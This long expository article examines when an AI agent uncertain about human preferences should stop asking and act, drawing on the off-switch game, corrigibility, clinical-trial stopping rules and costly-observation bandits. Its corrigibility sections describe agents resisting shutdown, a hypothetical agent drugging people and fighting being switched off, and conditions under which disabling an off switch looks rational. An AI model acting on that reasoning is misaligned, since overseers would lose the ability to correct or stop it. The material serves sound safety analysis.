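# When an agent unsure of human values should stop asking and act, given how many decisions remain

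## What a value-uncertain agent is and why it would ask

A value-uncertain agent tries to serve a person's preferences and holds a probability distribution over what they are. It might be a software assistant, a household robot or an idealised decision-maker in a proof. Researchers in AI safety took up the idea because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a machine that follows an incomplete instruction literally can do harm. The usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. A value-uncertain agent treats an instruction as incomplete evidence of what someone wants, so it has a reason to ask before it acts.

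Asking takes time and tries people's patience, so at some point the agent has to stop asking and act. When it should stop depends partly on how many decisions remain. An assistant that learns in January which hotels its employer dislikes can use that knowledge all year, but only once if January's booking is its last.

### The agent's options

A value-uncertain agent can do four things. It can ask the person a question about their preferences (a query). It can defer, letting the person decide what happens, as when an assistant proposes a booking and waits for a yes or no. It can experiment, taking an action partly to find out how well it suits the person. Or it can act on its best guess, choosing the action with the highest expected payoff under its current beliefs.

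*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) distinguishes asking from deferring. An agent that only asks can still go ahead after hearing "no", while one that defers has given up that freedom. In simple cases, both lead to the same outcome.

Each query carries a penalty, c, for the person's time, the delay and the annoyance, measured in the same units as the payoff. The agent weighs this penalty against the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. The remaining horizon, N, is the number of decisions the agent still expects to make. A stopping rule determines, from what the agent has learned so far, whether it asks again or stops asking and acts. The general theory of such rules grew out of Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests that examine data as they come in, and the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* lists hiring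 a secretary and replacing a machine among the theory's uses.

Experimenting is the subject of a related theory, that of bandit problems. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, define a bandit problem as a game between a learner and an environment that runs for n rounds, where n is the horizon. In each round the learner picks an action and the environment then reveals a reward. The learner sees only the reward for the action it picked, so trying one option means giving up the chance to use another. If there are two options and one has a known, fixed reward, the problem is called a "one-armed" bandit. An assistant faces this kind of problem if it can either book an untried hotel or do nothing, and can find out what the hotel is worth only by booking it.

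### Correction and shutdown

What a person tells an agent may also be a correction, or an order to stop. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction or shutdown and not to work against it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked at least four things of a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
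- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Most goals give an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because an agent that maximizes a fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) will usually score lower after being shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a formal condition under which a goal does not create this incentive. It calls a goal corrigible if the agent's set of optimal actions would stay the same even if proper signals could not change the goal. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking those signals.

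*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) sorts proposals for building corrigible agents into four kinds. Designers can make the agent indifferent to shutdown, keep it from learning that shutdown is possible, make it prefer shutdown, or make it uncertain about the utility function while believing that humans know that function. The fourth approach produces a value-uncertain agent.

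Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent tasked with maximizing the internal satisfaction of all humans and unsure only of what produces it. Such an agent would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and they expected it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty therefore helps only if it covers what the programmers may have got wrong and the agent treats an attempt to stop it as evidence about that.

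### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model in which the right kind of uncertainty gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown. A robot has one available action, which is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff.

The robot moves first. It can bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch, and act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

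| Robot's move | Payoff if the human presses the switch | Payoff if the human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human permits the action when U is zero or more and vetoes it otherwise. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. A robot that does not wait has to choose between acting and switching off on what it believes now, and the better of those two is worth max(E[U], 0). The difference is the incentive to defer:

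Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average, E[max(U, 0)], is at least the larger of E[U] and 0. This is the first theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. By the same theorem, if the robot gives some probability to a positive U and some to a negative U, then Δ is positive and waiting is the only best move.

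The size of Δ depends on how likely the robot is to be wrong, and how badly. When E[U] is positive, the robot would otherwise act, and Δ equals the expected loss that the veto prevents, E[max(−U, 0)]. When E[U] is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and Δ equals the expected benefit it would have missed, E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Δ is about 0.4σ when the mean is zero, but less than 0.01σ when the mean is two standard deviations above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the same pattern, with the incentive to wait rising with the variance of the belief and falling as E[U] moves away from zero in either direction.

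The robot in the off-switch game waits because the human's choice to allow or veto the action carries information about U. If a lightning strike replaced the human's veto, so that the action went ahead with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p·E[U]. This is never more than max(E[U], 0), so the robot would gain nothing by waiting. Uncertainty has no effect by itself either. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one.

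Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait, but also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in the conference version of *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), using a model in which each customer in a population gives the robot a noisy estimate of what an action is worth to them. The robot served the customers best when the variance of its belief equalled that of the correct Bayesian belief given the evidence. Extra variance reduced the robot's usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

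### The hotel example

Neth restates a 2019 example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, and Rob treats every value in that range as equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0.

Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, the midpoint of the range. That is better than doing nothing, so Rob would book if it couldn't reach Alice. Now suppose Rob can ask first. With probability 0.6, the hotel is worth more than 0 to Alice, and its average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise, Alice refuses and the payoff is 0. Asking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking. This gain equals the expected loss that asking avoids, since booking would have been a mistake with probability 0.4, with an average loss of 20, and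 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Asking and deferring have the same result here, since Rob would do what Alice says in either case. Knowing the exact figure would not help Rob any more than knowing its sign, which is enough to decide whether to book. So 8 is the most that any information about Alice's taste can add to this one decision.

Neth also works out the case of a more confident assistant, whose range runs from −10 to 90.

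| Rob's belief about the hotel's worth | Book unasked | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

For a uniform belief from −L to M, with M at least as large as L, the gain from asking is L²/(2(L + M)). Both ranges in the table are 100 wide, so the gain is proportional to the square of the worst loss, L. Cutting L to a quarter cuts the gain to a sixteenth. An assistant that is 90 per cent sure still does slightly better by asking, but a very small penalty for asking would make it better to act without asking.

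### Why free information never hurts in expectation

The off-switch result has the same form as an older theorem about evidence. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof depends on the order of averaging and picking the best act. An agent choosing without the evidence averages each act's payoff over all the possible findings and then picks the best act, while an agent choosing with the evidence picks the best act for each finding, and the payoffs are averaged afterwards. The average of the maxima cannot be smaller than the maximum of the averages, and it is larger unless a single act is best whatever the finding. So an answer has no value for a decision if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer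 was.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's argument to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson's version comes closest to the problem of the horizon because she considered a series of bets rather than a single choice. The bettor picks one gamble from a fixed menu for each of n events. More information never lowers the total expected gain, and each further bet gives the bettor another chance to use it.

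### What the result assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the game a "one-shot decision problem" and leave sequences of decisions to future work. One later version, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), adds partial observation and messages from the assistant but keeps the same three moves and still ends after one round. A one-round model can show that an agent has reason to ask now, but it can't account for how the answer might help with later decisions.

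The human in the theorem knows U and never errs. If the human makes mistakes or sends misleading signals, Δ can fall below zero. The human's veto is also the robot's only source of information about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

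Feedback is free, which means that asking carries no charge and also leaves the choice as it was. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. A question to Alice is free in this sense only if the room is still available when she replies and the question has not changed what she wants.

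The theorem also depends on assumptions about the agent. Neth notes that the agent must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability when it gets the answer. Hudson raises the more basic point that the agent must already be trying to maximize the human's utility, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. The off-switch game assumes an agent with the right aim and incomplete knowledge, but gives no method for building one.

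### Free questions and the remaining horizon

Suppose that Rob has N bookings left to make for Alice and may ask her before each one without penalty. Rob can always ignore her answer and make the booking it would have made anyway, so asking cannot lower its expected total for any N. Asking before the last booking still gains the full 8, because the answer arrives before Rob makes that booking. If Alice's taste stays the same and one answer covers every booking, the gain is 8N. A larger N therefore increases the gain, but asking is already the better choice at N = 1. Because asking carries no penalty, Rob has a reason to stop only when no further answer could change a booking.

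The number of decisions left affects whether an agent should ask in only two cases, when asking has a drawback and when the answer helps only with later decisions. Suppose asking takes away the equivalent of 10. Asking before the last booking would then leave Rob 2 worse off, so he should book without asking. With two bookings left and one answer that applies to both, asking gains 16, which outweighs the 10 lost. In the second case, Rob can learn Alice's opinion only from her remarks after the stay. They come too late for that booking and are useful only if another follows.

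## How many questions a known number of remaining decisions is worth

Suppose that one answer tells Rob everything he needs to know about Alice's taste, and that he has N identical bookings left to make. Asking gains Δ on each booking and costs c once, so he should ask if

NΔ > c

In the hotel example, Δ is 8. If asking a question reduces total value by 20, the answer is worth 16 with two bookings left and 24 with three, so Rob should ask only if at least three remain. The more confident assistant, whose range runs from −10 to 90, gains only 0.5 per booking and would need at least 41 remaining bookings to justify asking.

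If a question is worth asking, the assistant should ask it right away, because the gain from asking shrinks with each decision made without the answer. With five bookings left, asking before the first gains 40 − 20 = 20. Asking after two bookings gains only 4, and asking after three loses 4, so by then the assistant should drop the question. N counts only the decisions that the answer bears on. If Alice's view of a Paris hotel doesn't help predict her view of hotels in Rome, only the trips to Paris count.

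### Noisy answers

People misjudge what they will enjoy, so one answer is rarely enough. Let u be the hotel's true worth to Alice, and suppose that each answer equals u plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the errors are independent, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of s/√n. Rob books the hotel if the average is positive.

Rob loses something only when the average has the wrong sign, and then he loses |u|. The average is unlikely to have the wrong sign unless u is within roughly s/√n of zero. The probability that u is that close to zero is proportional to f(0) × s/√n, where f(0) is Rob's prior density at zero, the point where Alice is indifferent. A mistake there loses him only about s/√n, so his expected loss is proportional to f(0)s²/n. It therefore falls as 1/n, although the error in the average falls only as 1/√n.

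The exact constant takes one integral. If the hotel is worth u, the average has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−|u|√n/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected loss per decision is

∫ |u| Φ(−|u|√n/s) f(u) du

When n is large, only values of u near zero contribute, so we can replace f(u) with f(0). Substituting v = u√n/s gives 2f(0)(s²/n) times the integral of vΦ(−v) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1/4, so the loss per decision is about k/n, where k = f(0)s²/2.

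Over N decisions, the remaining mistakes and the questions together cost Nk/n + cn. One more question saves about Nk/n² and costs c. Setting these equal gives the best number of questions:

n* = √(Nk/c)

Rob's belief is uniform over a range 100 wide, so f(0) = 0.01. With s = 20, k is 2. If each question lowers the payoff by 2, n* is √N.

| Decisions left | Questions | Cost of questions | Expected loss from mistakes | Total per decision |
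|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0.04 |

An agent with a hundred times as many decisions should ask ten times as many questions, which is a tenth as many per decision. If each question costs four times as much, the agent should ask half as many. An agent that overestimates or underestimates N by a factor of four will ask twice or half as many questions as it should, which raises the total cost by only a quarter.

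### The same square root in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. A trial gives doctors evidence about which of two treatments is better, and that evidence is worth more when more patients are still waiting for treatment. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) proved that, for a broad class of outcomes and measures of benefit, the best trial size grows as the square root of the population, N. If doctors already know how well one of the treatments works, and benefit is proportional to the success rate, the formula reduces to √(Nk/c), where c is what a trial patient loses, on average, by not getting the better treatment.

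One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. An old treatment cures half of all patients, and the new one could have any cure rate from 0 to 1 with equal probability. At indifference, the prior density is 1 and the variance of a single outcome is 0.25, so k = 0.125. A patient in the trial has an expected cure rate of 0.5, compared with 0.625 for a patient who gets the better treatment, so c is also 0.125. For a population of 100, the formula gives a trial of 10 patients, and the exact optimum is 9.

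The approximation is rougher in a larger example, a vaccine trial among Navajo children with a population of 108,000 over 20 years. The exact optimum has 3,162 children on the vaccine and 1,585 on placebo, while the formula gives 3,524 and 2,089. Even so, Stallard and colleagues expected nearly the same number of disease cases in the population, 416.9 with the exact design and 417.4 with the approximate one.

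### Where the square-root rule fails

The formula never gives zero questions, even when zero is best. The confident assistant's density at indifference is also 0.01, so with s = 20 and c = 2 the formula gives it √N questions, the same as Rob. With nine bookings left, it would ask three questions, at a cost of 3 × 2 = 6. Even perfect knowledge of Alice's taste would gain it only 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so it would do better not to ask. The error comes from the term k/n, which grows without limit as n approaches zero, while the true loss from asking nothing is at most Δ per decision.

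The rule also assumes that Alice might be nearly indifferent to the hotel. If Rob knew that it was worth either 30 or −20 to her, f(0) would be zero. The probability of a mistake would then fall exponentially with the number of answers, and the best number of questions would grow only as the logarithm of N.

The errors may not be independent, which is a more serious problem for an agent that questions only one person. Alice may overrate every hotel by 10 when she imagines it in advance, and asking her again will not remove that error. If Rob does not know about a shared error of size b, it leaves an expected loss of about f(0)b²/2 per decision, however many questions he asks. With b = 10, that is 0.5 per booking, or 5,000 over 10,000 bookings, compared with a total of 400 in the table. Over a long horizon, Rob would gain far more from a different kind of evidence than from more answers of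 the same kind.

### When the best number is zero

Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, worked out when a trial is worth running. Their example compares two treatments for haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder. The newer regimen tailors preventive injections to each child, and the older one treats bleeds as they occur. Before any trial, the expected health benefit of the newer regimen was worth $96,000 per patient, with a standard deviation of about $50,000, and the regimen cost $61,032 more. A trial cost $1 million to set up, plus $5,000 per participant.

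For populations below about 3,000, the best choice was to run no trial and adopt the newer regimen on existing evidence. This threshold changed greatly when Pearce and colleagues varied the extra cost of the newer regimen.

| Extra cost per patient | Expected net benefit per patient | Population below which no trial pays |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $96,000 | 390,000 |
| $61,032 | $34,968 | about 3,000 |
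| $96,000 | $0 | 200 |
| $120,819 | −$24,819 | 640 |

The threshold is lowest when the two regimens look equally good beforehand. When one starts well ahead, it takes a large trial to change the decision, and a trial that large is worthwhile only for a large population. Similarly, if the assistant Rob is nearly sure that Alice will like a hotel, one noisy answer will almost never change his mind. That answer may be worth almost nothing to him, even if thirty answers together would be worth having.

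Just above the threshold, a trial adds little. For a population of 4,000, the best trial has 46 patients and an expected value of $141 million, while adopting the newer regimen immediately would be worth 4,000 × $34,968, or about $140 million. A trial of 268 patients, judged by the conventional 2.5 per cent significance level, would be worth only $109 million. It does worse than no trial mainly because it delays the switch to the newer regimen. Only one patient in five joins the trial, and while it runs, everyone outside it and half of those in it get the older regimen. About 1,200 patients would miss the treatment that was probably better.

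### Stopping answer by answer

An agent that decides in advance to ask ten questions will ask all ten even if the first four answers leave no doubt. An agent that reassesses after each answer can stop early, but it needs a rule for how much evidence is enough.

Frank Anscombe proposed a model of this problem in 1963, in a review of Peter Armitage's book on medical trials. In the model, N patients (the "patient horizon") each need one of two treatments. Doctors treat patients in pairs, giving each treatment to one member of the pair at random, and measure the difference in outcome. After n pairs they stop and give the remaining N − 2n patients whichever treatment seems better. If the treatments truly differ by μ, the total loss during the trial is n|μ|, because one patient in each pair gets the worse treatment. Choosing the worse treatment at the end adds a further loss of (N − 2n)|μ|.

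*Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data* (Chernoff and Petkau, 1979) computes the best stopping rule for this model. It replaces the sequence of pairs with a continuous flow of evidence and finds that a single curve covers every horizon, noise level and normal prior. The curve gives the one-sided p-value at which to stop, which depends only on the share of all obtainable information that the doctors already have. With little prior knowledge, that share is the fraction of the N patients already treated. The p-value here is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that the leading treatment is the worse one.

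| Share of information used | Stop if the p-value is below | Lead required, in standard deviations | Anscombe's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.08 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.33 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 1.44 | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.68 | 25% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.25 | 45% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Early in the trial, the p-value needed to stop is about equal to the share of all patients already treated. With 10,000 patients in total, doctors who have treated 100 should stop the trial if there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the leading treatment is worse. After 1,000 patients, a 7.5 per cent chance is low enough.

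The doctors can act on weaker evidence later because each additional pair still puts one patient on the worse treatment, while fewer patients remain to benefit from what the doctors learn. If 9,900 patients are waiting, a small reduction in the risk of a wrong choice is worth many more pairs. That reduction is worth almost nothing if only two are waiting, so the doctors should then choose whichever treatment is ahead.

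The last column shows Anscombe's approximation, which is to stop when the p-value falls below half the share used. It requires somewhat stronger evidence early and weaker evidence near the end. Chernoff and Petkau found that its expected loss was within about 6 per cent of the minimum in every case they tabulated. Their own curve, computed for a continuous flow of evidence, was still accurate for a horizon of only 100 patients.

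### What flexible stopping saves

Theodore Colton, in a companion paper to Anscombe's, derived the best size for a trial whose length is fixed in advance. If the prior standard deviation of μ equals the noise in one pair and neither treatment starts ahead, the best size is N/(3 + √(9 + 4N)) pairs. That is about 4 pairs for 100 patients and 49 for 10,000, so the best size again grows roughly with the square root of N.

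If all N patients are divided equally between the treatments, the expected loss is proportional to N. With the best fixed trial size, the loss grows as √N, and with the best flexible rule it grows only as (log N)². When N increases from 10,000 to a million, √N grows tenfold but (log N)² grows only 2.25-fold. The flexible trial loses less because it runs long only when the treatments are hard to tell apart, and in those cases each patient on the worse treatment loses little.

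A flexible stopping rule can still continue testing for too long. Colton also studied rules that stop when one treatment's cumulative lead reaches a preset total. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, pointed out that when the horizon N is very large, these rules require on the order of √N pairs even if one treatment is clearly inferior, when on the order of log N would be enough.

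Chernoff and Petkau found that if you stop as soon as no fixed batch of further observations seems worth taking, you stop far too early and often pick the worse treatment. This rule undervalues further observations because it ignores the option of stopping partway through a batch, once the evidence is clear. An assistant that compares "ask five more questions" with "act now" would ask too few questions for the same reason.

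Doctors seldom know exactly how many future patients, N, a result will affect, but the best flexible rule depends on N mostly through its logarithm. Chernoff remarked that little changed when N went from a million to ten billion.

### From patients to questions

An agent's remaining decisions correspond to the patients still waiting, each question to a pair of patients in the trial, and the person's preference between two actions to the difference between the treatments. The analogy holds well for the general results that more remaining decisions justify more questions, that the best number of questions grows more slowly than N, and that asking none can be best when few decisions remain or the prior is strong. It holds less well for the exact stopping curve, because a question and a trial pair involve different losses.

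In Anscombe's model, the harm to trial patients depends on how much the treatments differ, which is what the doctors are trying to learn. If the treatments are equally good, a long trial harms nobody. A question, however, takes up Alice's time whether or not she cares about the outcome, so an agent can use up much of her patience on choices that hardly matter to her.

The model fits questioning better if it includes a loss for each observation. R. J. Maurice included one in a 1959 model of industrial production. Chernoff described the extreme case, in which the loss from a wrong choice is a fixed multiple of the difference between the options and the trial does not use up any of the horizon. Rob's problem has this form if he asks all his questions before the first booking, each question loses him c, and a wrong policy then loses him N|u|.

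Rob needs roughly s²/u² answers to find out whether the hotel is worth more or less than zero, at a total cost of cs²/u². Asking is worthwhile only if this is less than N|u|, so |u| must exceed about (cs²/N)^(1/3). With s = 20 and c = 2, this threshold is 2 for 100 bookings and about 0.4 for 10,000. If Alice's preference is weaker than that, Rob does better to stop asking and pick either option. He can't know at the start that her preference is this weak, but a run of answers that average close to zero is evidence that it is.

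With the best stopping rule of this kind, the total expected loss grows as the cube root of N for large N. This is slower than the √N growth from asking a fixed number of questions, but faster than the (log N)² growth in the medical model. The longer Rob goes on asking, the more doubt he can accept about which option is better when he stops, even though the number of bookings stays the same. This is because a long series of answers without a clear result means that the stakes are small.

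The ethical problem also differs. Armitage objected to Anscombe's model because a doctor has a duty to give each patient the treatment the doctor believes is best, and continuing a trial after one treatment appears better violates that duty. Chernoff and Petkau suggested adding a penalty for each use of a treatment the doctor believes is inferior. An agent that only asks questions gives nobody an inferior option, and the person it bothers is usually the one who benefits from the answer. The objection does apply if the agent learns by trying things out on people.

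Doctors in Anscombe's model also cannot reopen the trial once they have chosen a treatment. Rob can ask Alice again at any time, and he may learn from how earlier bookings turned out, sometimes at a loss. But if he learns nothing new, he has no reason to return to a question he has rightly decided not to ask, because each booking leaves fewer in which to use the answer.

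## Bandit problems in which the agent pays to see whether it did well

In the previous section, Rob asked all his questions before booking anything. But often he can learn what Alice thinks of a hotel only by sending her there and asking afterwards. So for each booking he has to choose where to send her and whether to ask how it went.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a bandit problem in which the agent picks one of K options each round and decides whether to pay c to see the reward. The reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent no longer sees rewards, but the task and what the supervisor would have thought of each action stay the same.

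The agent tries to minimize its expected regret over n rounds:

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + cQ_t) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to n

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one option has an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.5. If an agent picks the worse option in 10 of 100 rounds and pays 0.5 to see each of 20 rewards, its expected regret is 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12, of which 10 comes from the queries.

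If the query cost c is zero, this is an ordinary bandit problem. If c is very large, the agent should never pay and should always choose the option that looked best at the start. The answer arrives only after the action, so paying in the last round is never worthwhile. For the same reason, these queries can't prevent a bad action in the current round, unlike a query that guards against catastrophe.

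### Why the agent asks first and then stops for good

Krueger and colleagues argue that the best policy pays for a number of rounds and then never pays again. An agent that doesn't pay learns nothing, so it starts the next round with the same beliefs and one fewer round in which to use an answer. The same reasoning kept Rob from returning to a question he had rightly dropped.

Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved in *The Price of Knowledge* that an agent loses nothing by asking all its questions first. Their proof rearranges any plan into this order. Suppose Rob has a plan for ten bookings in which he asks Alice about the first, fourth and seventh. He can make those three first, in the same order, and postpone the other seven. He learns nothing from the bookings he doesn't ask about, so postponing them doesn't change what the plan tells him to do next. Alice's taste is stable, so her answers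 are as likely to be favourable now as later.

After the third answer, Rob knows which seven bookings the plan would have made without asking. He picks one of them at random and repeats it seven times. Seven times the average regret of those bookings equals their total regret, so the expected regret is the same as under the original plan. Rob can usually do better, because he now has all three answers before he makes any of the seven bookings and can choose the hotel they favour instead of picking at random.

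### When asking should start again

The argument assumes that Alice's taste is stable. If her taste drifts, Rob becomes less certain during the months when he doesn't ask, so a question that wasn't worth asking in March may be worth asking in September. Dance (2023), in *Optimal policies and restless bandits for making costly observations*, considers an agent that pays to measure a single drifting quantity. The best policy is to measure again whenever the agent's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

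Drift also makes each query less useful. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied agents with a fixed number of queries. They found that the agent can't wait arbitrarily long between queries, because it might miss a change. Their algorithm reserves some queries for every stretch of time and adds more if it falls behind an even pace. The lowest achievable worst-case regret with B queries is proportional to 1/√B if rewards are stable and, up to logarithmic factors, to 1/B^(1/3) if they drift. Halving the regret therefore takes four times as many queries with stable rewards and eight times as many with drifting ones.

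The argument also assumes that the agent learns nothing in rounds when it doesn't pay. If Rob overhears Alice complaining about a hotel he was sure she liked, he has a new reason to ask. The same is true if he faces an unfamiliar kind of decision. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, developed a rule for agents whose options change from round to round. The agent keeps an upper bound on its expected regret per round and pays if

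(rounds left) × (the amount by which the answer would lower the bound) > c

Under this rule, an agent can go a long time without asking and then ask about something new. Tucker and colleagues tested the rule on data from Yahoo's front page, where the agent chose which article to show each reader. The agent performed as well as a regression model that had been given all the data in advance for free.

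Finally, the agent has to either know when the rounds will end or assume a short horizon and double it each time the assumed end passes. Each doubling lengthens the remaining horizon, so an agent that had stopped asking may have reason to start again. In the front-page test, an agent using this method did no worse than one that knew the horizon.

### Why the worst case grows as n^(2/3)

In an ordinary bandit problem with n trials, the worst-case regret grows as √n. If the average rewards of two options differ by d, the agent needs roughly 1/d² trials to tell them apart. Each trial of the worse option loses d, so the agent loses about 1/d while learning. If it never learns which is better, it can lose up to nd. The two losses are equal when d is 1/√n, and both are then √n. Regret is lower when d is larger, because the agent detects the difference sooner, and when d is smaller, because each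 wrong choice loses less.

If the agent must pay c for each observation, learning costs about c/d². The break-even difference is then about (c/n)^(1/3), as with Rob's questions in the previous section, and the regret at that difference is about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). The table ignores constant factors and sets c to 1.

| Rounds | Hardest difference, d | Paid observations | Worst-case regret | Worst-case regret if observing is free |
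|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |

Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in either c or n. The result fits an older classification of problems with limited feedback, which Krueger and colleagues apply here. A problem is trivial if its worst-case regret is zero, easy if the regret grows as n^(1/2), hard if it grows as n^(2/3), and hopeless if it grows as n. Charging for observations moves the bandit problem from easy to hard.

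The previous section gave a slower rate for the best stopping rule, the cube root of the number of decisions, because it averaged over everything Rob thought Alice might want. The hardest differences are near (c/n)^(1/3), and under a smooth prior the chance of a difference that small is also roughly proportional to (c/n)^(1/3). Multiplying this chance by the worst-case regret gives c^(2/3)n^(1/3).

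The number of questions also depends on whether the agent prepares for the average case or the worst one. After m answers, the expected loss per decision is proportional to 1/m on average, which leads to the square-root rule. In the worst case it is proportional to 1/√m, and the best fixed number of questions grows as (n/c)^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds and c = 1, ignoring constants, the agent would ask about 100 questions if it prepares for the average case and 460 if it prepares for the worst.

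If the difference d stays fixed while n grows, regret grows only as the logarithm of n. Schur and colleagues showed that each inferior option then contributes regret proportional to (d + c)/d². With d = 0.1, this factor is 10 when observing is free (c = 0) and 110 when c = 1. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) presents algorithms that need no advance information about whether the environment is stable. The algorithms' regret grows roughly logarithmically in a stable environment, and as n^(2/3) if an adversary sets the rewards. In this paper's model, the agent can also pay to see the rewards of options it didn't choose.

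Some questions cost more than others, and asking a cheap one may make an expensive one unnecessary. Schur and colleagues built an algorithm that learns about costly options from similar, cheaper ones. In one test, they kept raising the cost of observing one option while the others still cost 1. The algorithm's regret barely changed, while the earlier methods' regret rose.

### Why the usual exploration rules fail

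Bandit algorithms usually explore in one of two ways. An optimistic algorithm picks the option with the highest plausible reward, which favors options whose rewards are uncertain. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of rewards at random from the agent's beliefs and picks the option with the highest reward in that set.

Neither method can determine when the agent should pay. Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that both choose an action as if the rewards were already known. An agent that knows the rewards gains nothing by paying c to see one, so an agent using either method never pays. Learning the value of each action by trial and error also fails, because the agent finds that every action is worth c less when it pays to see the result, and so it learns not to pay.

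A more natural approach is to estimate how much one more answer would improve the next choices, and to pay if the improvement exceeds c. An agent that does this stops asking too early, because one answer usually isn't enough to change its choice. Suppose Alice enjoys 60 per cent of her stays at a familiar hotel. Rob has also tried a newer one, where she enjoyed 5 stays out of 10. If he began by treating every success rate as equally likely, his estimate for the newer hotel is 6/12, or 50 per cent. Another good report would raise it only to 7/13, about 54 per cent, and he would still book the familiar hotel. The estimated value of one more report is therefore zero, however many bookings remain.

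Four good reports in a row would raise the estimate to 62.5 per cent and change Rob's choice. Knowing the newer hotel's true success rate would add about 0.0195 enjoyable stays per booking, or 195 over 10,000 bookings. Rob can see this value only if he considers several questions together.

In principle, an agent could find the best policy by considering every possible sequence of choices and answers. With rewards of 0 or 1, the number of cases grows as n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of options. For 10,000 rounds and six options, that is about 10^48 cases.

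### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues proposed an approximation that looks several questions ahead. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates m, the number of observations in a row that would bring the second-best option level with the leader. For an option seen T times with an estimated gap of d, the estimate is 2((T + 1)d)², rounded up. The agent uses the smallest such value among the options behind the leader, and never less than 1.
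2. It estimates the regret it should expect if it chose the leader in every remaining round.
3. If cm is less than α times that regret, it pays for an observation. A standard bandit algorithm chooses which option to try. The constant α sets how willing the agent is to pay.
4. Otherwise it chooses the leader in every remaining round and never pays again.

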